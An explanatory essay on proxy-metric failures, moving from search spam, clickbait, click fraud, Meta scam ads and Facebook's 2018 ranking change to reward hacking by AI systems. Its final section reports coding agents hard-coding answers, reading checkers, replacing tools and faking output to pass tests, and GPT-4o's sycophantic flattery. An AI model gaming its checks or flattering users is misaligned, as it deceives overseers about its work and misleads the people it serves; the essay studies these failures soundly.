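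On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI-written answers in search. PPC Land (2026) reports that the change added no new rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains that a site that uses spam tactics to get into these answers now risks the same penalties as one that uses them to rank highly. Penalties may deter a business that depends on Google for visitors, but they matter less to someone who can abandon a website after a week.

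### Clickbait as a competition between creators

Creators on a recommender can raise engagement by making better content or by using tricks such as sensational headlines, and most can do both. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model the choice as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g. In their simplest example:

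- engagement = q + g
- the creator's cost = q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1
- the viewer's benefit = α + q − g/t

Here γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality, α is the benefit to the viewer of content made with no effort, and t is the viewer's tolerance for gaming. The platform shows the item with the most engagement among those whose benefit to the viewer is at least zero, because the viewer would refuse the others. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows the item, and bears the cost of making it whether or not it is shown.

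If α and t are both 1, viewers accept up to one unit of gaming in an item with no quality. Each further unit of gaming requires another unit of quality to keep them. Gaming and quality therefore rise together, and the most engaging items have the most of both. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for any group of viewers who share the same tolerance, as long as gaming takes creators some effort or money.

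With two creators, an item's chance of winning must equal its cost, or one of them could profit from changing strategy. Each creator therefore spends a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and whoever spends more wins. The table gives averages for the items that viewers see.

| Platform ranks by | Cost of gaming (γ) | Quality | Gaming | Benefit to viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
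| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.00 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Quality | Any above 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | Any above 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

When gaming takes little effort, creators can make high-quality content, but they use that quality to get viewers to tolerate more gaming. Viewers get almost no net benefit and would be better off with random recommendations of content that took no effort to make.

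Raising the cost of gaming reduces average quality, because creators spend more of their money on the first unit of gaming, which requires no quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform might therefore improve quality by being more open about its metric, which would make gaming cheaper. But in this example viewers benefit less as gaming gets cheaper, so openness would be a mistake for a platform that cares about them.

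The platform has a reason to tolerate the gaming here, because with γ at 0.1, average engagement is about 2.0 if it ranks by engagement and 0.67 if it ranks by quality. But Immorlica and colleagues show that when viewers differ in their tolerance, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. A platform can't discover this by re-ranking its existing content, because the loss comes from what creators make afterwards.

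The model assumes that viewers know how much they will benefit before they watch. That fits a familiar channel better than a misleading thumbnail, which works because viewers don't know. For clicks, Immorlica and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which viewers leave the platform altogether if their benefit falls below zero. Platforms also often can't achieve the ideal of ranking by quality, because they can't measure quality directly.

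A test of the link between gaming and quality used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their feeds. It measured gaming by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The two had a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This does little to support the model, because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracted attention, angry tweets would get more likes even if their quality was no better than average.

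Creators can also game watch time. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) cites Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who argues that watch time rewarded conspiracy theories. A video that convinces people that other media are lying gives them a reason to keep watching YouTube. Misleading thumbnails raise clicks more easily than watch time, so YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time made them less valuable and, if Chaslot is right, made conspiracy theories more valuable. Publishers adapted similarly after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

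### Fake clicks on ads

In click fraud, someone with no interest in the product clicks on an ad or has a program do it. A website owner who earns a share of the revenue from each click can do this to earn more, which is a cobra effect. A competitor can do it to use up an advertiser's budget, which is closer to the Campbell form because nobody is paying the competitor for clicks. Both kinds of fraud break the causal link between clicks and customers.

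Suppose an ad network charges advertisers $1 a click and passes 60 cents to the site that shows the ad. A thousand fake clicks cost the advertiser $1,000 and earn the site owner $600. The network keeps the other $400 unless it detects the fraud and refunds the money, so it has a short-term reason to look for fraud less carefully than the advertiser would like. But advertisers will eventually spend less if their clicks bring no sales.

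Thomas and Uminsky note that people also use fake clicks, reviews and followers to move ordinary content up in search results and recommendations, and that whole marketplaces sell the fake reviews and followers.

### Scam ads at Meta

A scammer has an advantage in an ad auction even if every click is real. A shop that makes $20 on a $100 pair of shoes can pay at most $20 in advertising for each buyer. A scammer who takes the $100 and sends nothing can pay nearly five times as much. The auction ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted click rate, and offers that are too good to be true may also attract more clicks. A platform that ranks ads this way will select for scams unless it works to exclude them.

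The best public evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in late 2025, in stories reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its platforms showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found a lower figure but declined to give it.

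Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95% probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. If the estimates are accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are scammers, and all 100 may continue advertising. Meta charges suspected scammers more to win an auction. These penalties should reduce the number of scam ads, but Meta also earns more from each one that runs. Stone said that in tests after the penalties began, reports of scams fell and total ad revenue declined slightly.

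The ranking model added to the problem. It personalizes ads by interest, so people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more scam ads. Scammers created the ads, but the model showed them to the people most likely to respond, as it would have done for any product.

According to one document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That limit was about 4% of the $3.5 billion that, according to another document, Meta earned every six months from just the scam ads with "higher legal risk". Revenue lost by blocking honest ads by mistake also counted toward the limit. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta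 had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

Meta's business in China comes closer to an experiment. Ads for scams and other banned content made up about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China, which was over $18 billion in 2024. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

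Meta created another cobra effect in China by paying agencies a commission of roughly 10% on the ads they brought in, including scam ads. It also left the agencies' suspicious ads running until a person had reviewed them, which could take days. In early 2025 Meta tried the standard remedy for a cobra effect and began to pay less to agencies that brought in too many scams, but many agencies did not change their behaviour. When staff sampled 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, over 75% of the spending came from accounts with the protections given to partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners, and another answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

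Whether this was a Goodhart failure for Meta depends on its goal. If Meta wanted revenue over the next few years, the metric served that goal, and the losses fell on users whose savings were gone. But if its goal included users' trust, or revenue that would survive regulation, the metric failed and Meta knew about it.

### How much of the record is the outsiders' doing?

In search, outsiders cause most of the documented failures, since much of the spam would not exist if nobody could profit from a high ranking. But Google's presumption that a page is as good as its site gives spammers a reason to publish on reputable sites. Google's regional policies could help separate these two causes. If ranking casino pages on their own merits in Europe works as well as penalizing them does elsewhere, then the presumption was the main cause.

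In recommenders, the failure comes more evenly from creators and the ranking model. Creators make clickbait on purpose, but a model that maximizes clicks will also promote thumbnails that nobody meant to be misleading. A platform could estimate the creators' share by using the same ranking model on videos made before and after it announced a new metric. If clicks were just as misleading for the older videos, the creators' response to the metric would explain little of the failure.

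In advertising, scammers supply the ads and the platform decides how many of them run. The share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads fell by half within about six months, then rose almost to its earlier level, though the supply of willing scammers probably changed much less. So a large part of the problem depended on what Meta was willing to do. eBay's wasted spending on search ads, by contrast, involved no fraud.

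There seems to be no study of whether public reporting favours failures that can be blamed on someone, but outsiders' tricks are easier to see than a ranking model's errors. Journalists can test a trick themselves, as Germain did. Google's public list of spam policies also includes practices that harm visitors without necessarily raising a page's rank. For example, Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) added interfering with the browser's back button to the list.

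A platform can be blamed even when outsiders game its metric. The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, blames Meta's blocking thresholds and business decisions, although criminals made the ads. Reuters also focused on Meta. The cases most likely to be missing from such a database are those in which nobody intended anything, such as a model that overrates a video by chance.

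People may also blame outside actors for manipulation that didn't happen. In April 2019 Chaslot collected 84,695 YouTube videos and found that YouTube was recommending one from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, alongside videos from an unusually wide range of channels, though it had only about 55,000 views. Thomas and Uminsky cite a news report in which Chaslot took the recommendations as a sign that Russians had become adept at manipulating the algorithm. But the number of recommendations would be the same if YouTube's model had overrated the video without any manipulation by RT.

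## How did the kinds combine in Facebook's 2018 ranking change?

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the site, by how much "meaningful social interaction" each post was likely to produce. Outsiders know a lot about this change because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed many of the company's internal documents in 2021. The firm, the ranking model and outside actors all contributed to what went wrong, through different mechanisms.

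### What Facebook wanted and what it counted

Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have more meaningful social interactions (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri, the head of News Feed, described the aim as connecting more with people and consuming less media in isolation (*Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, 2018). Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

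*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the internal documents, describes a second goal, which was to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. Facebook's data scientists never worked out why engagement had declined, but they concluded that video and other professional content had probably contributed.

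As a proxy for meaningful interaction, Facebook used a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, other reshare, RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. As on Twitter, the ranking relied on predictions. Mosseri said Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about.

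In an invented example, a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's photo of her dog and a 1% chance of commenting on it. Ignoring the adjustments, the photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. An article insulting the user's home town has a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.02 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.42. Even if angry reactions earned no points, the article would still score 1.22.

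Facebook also used a component called "downstream MSI", which moved a post up in someone's feed if Facebook predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. The stated goal was interaction between friends and family, but this component could reward a post for arguments among people the viewer had never met.

### Complaints from publishers and parties

In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments fell more slowly than before, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. The metric was working reasonably well if Facebook's goal was to stop people from drifting away, but probably not if the goal was users' well-being.

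That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are "guilty of saying". It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 30 points each, those shares and comments would be worth as much as 870,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He also had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

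Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. According to an internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. A security company, Constella Intelligence, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% over 15 months. But that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could explain the increase.

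Public data have the same weakness, since they don't show what caused a change. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) describes a report by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that articles on divisive topics had risen. Near the end of 2018, local Republican parties began to get more interaction than local Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes one of the researchers, who said nobody can identify the cause without the algorithm. Salon's *Facebook algorithm may favor GOP over Democrats* (2022) reports Meta's reply that the explanation "doesn't add up".

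*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) analysed what publishers posted, using a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. Politics made up a 15.5% larger share of posts in the first year after the change than expected from earlier trends, and a 22.1% larger share over four years, although the number of political posts hardly changed.

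Zaman and colleagues think Facebook filtered out non-political posts. But their data cover what pages published, not what Facebook showed people, so a simpler explanation is that pages published fewer non-political posts. If both first-year estimates are right, total output was about 13% lower than predicted. Some publishers may have given up on Facebook instead of turning to politics. Facebook also made other changes around that time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists one against "engagement bait" in December 2017 and one favouring trusted news sources eight days after Zuckerberg's announcement.

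### What Facebook changed afterwards

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) traces the emoji weights through the same documents. In 2017 Facebook gave each of the five new reactions the value of five likes, and in 2018 it cut this to four. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed reducing the value of anger that year, but the company decided not to weight emotions differently. In 2020 it cut every reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it lowered anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

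Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation, though Merrill and Oremus don't describe how the company made the comparison. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* disputes the article's account and describes engineers who simply had to decide how to weight new signals. That fits the original weights, which were the same for anger and love. But a mistaken weight promotes the same posts even if nobody meant to promote anger.

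Facebook was slower to change the weight on reshares. In April 2019 one of its data scientists proposed limiting posts that had travelled far from their original audience. In tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

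Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, replied that any optimization "gets exploited or taken advantage of" and that Facebook had a team to limit this. He was treating the failure mainly as gaming by outsiders, but the anger weight was not an example of that. He also said that for politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, noting that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone's point is fair, but a ranking can make feeds worse without being the source of those divisions.

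### The experiments of 2020

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics ran experiments on consenting users. Princeton political scientist Andrew Guess was the lead author of two of the resulting papers, one on a feed in reverse chronological order and the other on a feed without reshares (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshares from the feeds of a random group of US users for three months. Reshares make up an estimated 25% of the posts people see on Facebook, according to the R Street Institute. Users without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news.

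The chronological feed, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, increased the amount of untrustworthy content people saw. The share of such content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary ranked feed. A third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, who saw less uncivil language as a result. None of the three experiments measurably changed people's political attitudes.

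In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, took the papers as further evidence that the platforms' main features don't cause harmful polarization by themselves. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics also stressed in its announcement that algorithms are "extremely influential" in what people experience on the platforms. What people saw matters more for the 2018 change than their attitudes do, because Facebook had not promised to make anyone less partisan.

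Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found a problem with the chronological comparison. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed, some of them meant to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. In separate data from Meta, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Even if the emergency changes caused that whole drop throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share without them would have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This figure is rough because the first 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election and the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently.

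According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. He considered the studies rigorous, but Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* also quotes him saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

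Another reason not to judge the 2018 formula by the chronological result is that the experiment tested a partly repaired ranking. By late September 2020, Facebook had already reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts and was removing the anger weight. The experiment also compared that ranking with an unranked feed, while the relevant comparison for the 2018 formula is with the 2017 ranking.

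### Placing the parts in the grid

The table places each part by mechanism and optimizer, using the grid from the earlier discussion of who optimizes.

| What happened | Mechanism | Optimizer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook slowed the fall in comments while users rated their feeds worse | Causal break | Firm | Company tests for comments, surveys for quality |
| Angry reactions counted as a sign of interest | Noise | Ranking model | Internal correlations, then the results of removing the weight |
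| Posts spread far along chains of reshares | Extreme range | Ranking model | Company tests and the reshare experiment |
| Penalties failed on posts with enormous scores | Extreme range | Ranking model | Internal analysis of scores |
| Live video got up to 600 times the usual weight | Extreme range | Firm | An internal document |
| Publishers and parties posted harsher content | Causal break | Outside actors | Testimony |
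| People posted one-character comments to raise a score | Causal break | Outside actors | Internal documents, without figures |

The first classification assumes that the goal was well-being. Research on the conversations people were already having couldn't show that provoking more comments would also be good for them.

The anger weight fits the noise row least well. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show that they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show them more of it. This error wasn't random, so Facebook couldn't have removed it by shrinking every score towards the average and had to stop counting the reaction instead.

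For reshares, the distance between the viewer and the original poster matters. An internal memo found that users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and that posts from close connections were more trustworthy. The model favoured posts that would spread beyond close connections. The experiments support the claim that reshares carried more untrustworthy news, but the evidence about meaningfulness comes only from the memo.

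The penalties are a clearer case. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving usually pushed it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, which was enough to keep a post at the top even after halving.

### If publishers had not adapted, or only they had

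Even if no publisher had responded to the change, the ranking model would still have promoted the most argumentative existing posts. The anger weight, the downstream predictions and the unlimited scores would all have done damage. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests that a feedback loop between the ranking and users' engagement could by itself increase both political segregation and low-quality news.

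The reshare experiment comes closest to testing this, because changing a small group's feeds gave publishers little reason to post differently. Even without new adaptation by publishers, reshares brought untrustworthy news into people's feeds. But publishers had already had more than two years to adjust to the 2018 formula, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of that news they would have produced without it. Some effects did depend on that adjustment, including a Polish party's posting 80% negative material and the flood of comments consisting of a full stop.

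If publishers had written for comments while Facebook ranked posts by something unrelated to comments, their followers would still have seen harsher posts, and comment counts would have become a worse measure of conversation. But the ranking would not have pushed those posts up people's feeds, and publishers would have had less reason to continue once they noticed that harshness did not bring them a larger audience.

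People with chronological feeds in 2020 saw more untrustworthy content than people with the ranked feed. Their feeds ignored the ranking score but still contained posts that publishers had written with it in mind. That may explain some of the difference, but chronological feeds also favour whoever posts most often, which may explain some of it too.

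## How does a single AI agent fail its proxy?

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what went wrong. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. This score, called the reward, is a proxy for what the developers want. Usually no creator, advertiser or spammer takes part, so a failure has to come from the developers, the training process or the agent.

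### The training process and the trained agent

Suppose developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. During training, a few of its programs happen to hard-code the expected answers. Those programs pass, so training makes hard-coding more common. The training process is the optimizer here. The agent may keep hard-coding answers without ever considering how it is scored, much as a ranking model can promote misleading thumbnails without representing what a click is.

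A more capable agent might instead work out that a hidden program will check its work, and look for that program. The agent itself is then trying to get a high score. The two agents could hand in identical code, but they respond differently when the developers change the tests. An agent with a trained habit keeps it until the next round of training, while one that reasons about its score can change its approach during the task.

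Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort reward hacking into four levels by what the system exploits:

- **Feature:** surface traits that tend to score well, such as length or flattery.
- **Representation:** shortcuts that reach an acceptable answer without the work, such as made-up reasoning.
- **Evaluator:** the blind spots of the model or program that does the scoring.
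- **Environment:** the tests, logs or tools through which people check the system.

They expect systems to move down this list as their capabilities grow. Training alone can easily explain a preference for long answers. An agent that rewrites a test file looks more deliberate, but training could also have rewarded an accidental edit, so we can't tell from the level alone whether the agent or its training did the optimizing.

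Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model that had gone through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one family of models on one benchmark, and Ulurmak and Kurban call it suggestive.

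### A reward model pushed too far

When no program can check an answer, developers often use a reward model to score it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of what happens under heavy optimization against such a model. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the humans and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons, optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

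Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both optimize a language model's answers against a proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. This is pure selection, like choosing the top ad out of 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and each step starts from the result of the previous one.

To put both on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original system's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a gold score of 0 at the start, the formulas that fitted best were:

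- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data, among other things. Roughly, α is the benefit of optimization and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, more optimization lowers the gold score although the proxy score keeps rising.

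The next table uses invented constants for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and assumes the proxy score is 1.3 times d. The last two columns split the gap between the scores according to Gao and colleagues' interpretation.

| Answers per question | Proxy score | Gold score | Regressional part of gap | Extremal part of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.47 | 1.18 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
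| 1,000 | 3.16 | 1.25 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| 60,000 | 4.11 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 5.77 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 3.94 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers per question. Real proxy scores were less regular than this, and Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that predicted them well. But the gold formula for best-of-n, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

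Gao and colleagues sorted their results into the four kinds of Goodhart failure. Ordinary noise in a reward model would only slow the rise of the gold score, so they attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the gold score's eventual fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, but beyond some length, adding more stops helping. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which fits this explanation if larger models handle unfamiliar answers better.

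Length could also produce a causal failure. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a proxy may reward length itself, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected causal failure to look like regressional failure in their data. They expected no adversarial effects, which they defined as the language model actively manipulating the proxy, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough. They warned that their formulas might stop working once models became capable of this.

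No experiment separated the kinds of failure, so this sorting is an interpretation of two constants. The rare, very large errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied could also make the gold score fall after a peak. If such errors were independent of quality, the gold score could only fall back to where it started, whereas the best-of-n formula eventually goes below zero. With the constants in the table, the formula goes below zero only at about 200 billion answers per question, so experiments of a practical size might not distinguish the two explanations.

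If the interpretation is right, it affects which remedies work. Developers can collect fresh judgments during training and build a new reward model each time. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times adds βd ln k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning. The fresh judgments reduce the extremal loss but not the regressional loss. Another common remedy, penalizing movement away from the original model, worked no better in their experiments than stopping training early.

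They also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, although the larger model might be expected to exploit the proxy more. This is weak evidence about capability in general, because it covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

### Why the gain reverses

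Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They represent an agent as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The agent's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action, so a reward corresponds to a direction in the space of points. The proxy reward and the true reward point in different directions. Because the agent's actions are limited, the points it can reach form a solid with flat faces.

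In an invented example, a coding agent has five hours. It spends x hours finding the causes of bugs and y hours getting tests to pass. The true reward is 2x + y, and the proxy is y. The agent starts with x = 3 and y = 0, which leaves two hours idle and gives a true reward of 6.

At first, training moves the agent straight in the direction of the proxy, so it spends its idle hours passing tests. At x = 3 and y = 2, the true reward has risen to 8. With no idle hours left, the agent can then raise the proxy only by taking time from finding causes. It ends at x = 0 and y = 5, where the true reward has fallen to 5. Neth's example of happiness and beauty followed the same pattern.

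The angle between the proxy and the true reward stays at 63 degrees throughout. When the agent reaches the edge of what is possible, it turns and follows that edge in a direction 108 degrees from the true reward, so every further step along the edge lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the edges, the first stretch of training always raises the true reward. After that, each new edge changes the agent's direction, and further training may lower the true reward.

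They tested how often this happens by training agents in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This isn't an estimate for commercial systems, whose developers don't choose rewards at random.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the rewards is at most θ, and they scale the proxy so that moving one unit in its direction raises it by 1. They should stop when the gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ. In the example, the threshold is sin 63°, or about 0.89. The gain is 1 on the first stretch and about 0.71 along the edge, so training stops at the peak. If the designers wrongly believed the angle was at most 40°, the threshold would be 0.64 and training would continue past the peak to the bad end of the edge.

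The rule prevented the fall in every experiment. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall. A developer who can tolerate some risk may do better without it.

Here the training process does all the optimizing. The agent is only a set of frequencies and cannot observe its reward, so this is an extremal failure without an adversary.

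### Users' ratings and GPT-4o

The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments was right by definition, but real judgments can differ from what people want. A well-known example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

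Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal. That signal "had been holding sycophancy in check", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and ratings have 30%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.62. If the main signal's weight drops to 40% and that of ratings rises to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

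OpenAI was also an optimizer, because it decided to launch the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI went ahead because of good results in A/B tests with users. The tests had much the same weakness as Microsoft's experiment with the Bing bug, in which the metric rose before the harm could show. In its statement of 29 April, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concedes that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

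The failure looks causal, since a more flattering answer can get a better rating without being more useful. It may also have been partly extremal, because OpenAI still considers the ratings often useful, and they may have become misleading only when they were given too much weight. OpenAI also said that changes to memory and data freshness may have contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

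The people who pressed the buttons were rating answers they had received, so no outsider gamed this metric. If enough users rewarded flattery, training would favour it whether or not GPT-4o knew about the ratings. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a result by Shapira and Benade that supports this account: whether training on people's preferences makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the bias in the comparisons it learns from.

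### Exploits in coding tasks

Coding agents have more ways to raise a score than chatbots because they can run commands and change files. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, searched for flaws in 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks that check the agent's work automatically. For each task, they told the agent to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed that agents could cheat on 331 tasks, or about 18%.

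The released dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits by three models. When told to cheat on tasks where cheating was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task properly in 42% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. These percentages are weak evidence of how often each model would cheat without being told to.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) classifies four of the dataset's eleven exploit categories by kind of Goodhart failure and leaves the labelling of individual runs to future work. The last column of this table applies the definitions and tests used for platforms. A run can belong to several categories.

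| Exploit | Runs | Belenky and colleagues | By the earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that passes but does no real work | 2,243 | Extremal | Causal break |
| Made-up output | 1,071 | Extremal | Causal break |
| Loophole in the instructions | 849 | Causal | Causal break |
| Reading the checking program or the answers | 529 | Adversarial | Causal break |
| Replacing system tools | 428 | Not placed | Causal break |
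| Trivially simple method that happens to pass | 339 | Not placed | Noise or extreme range |

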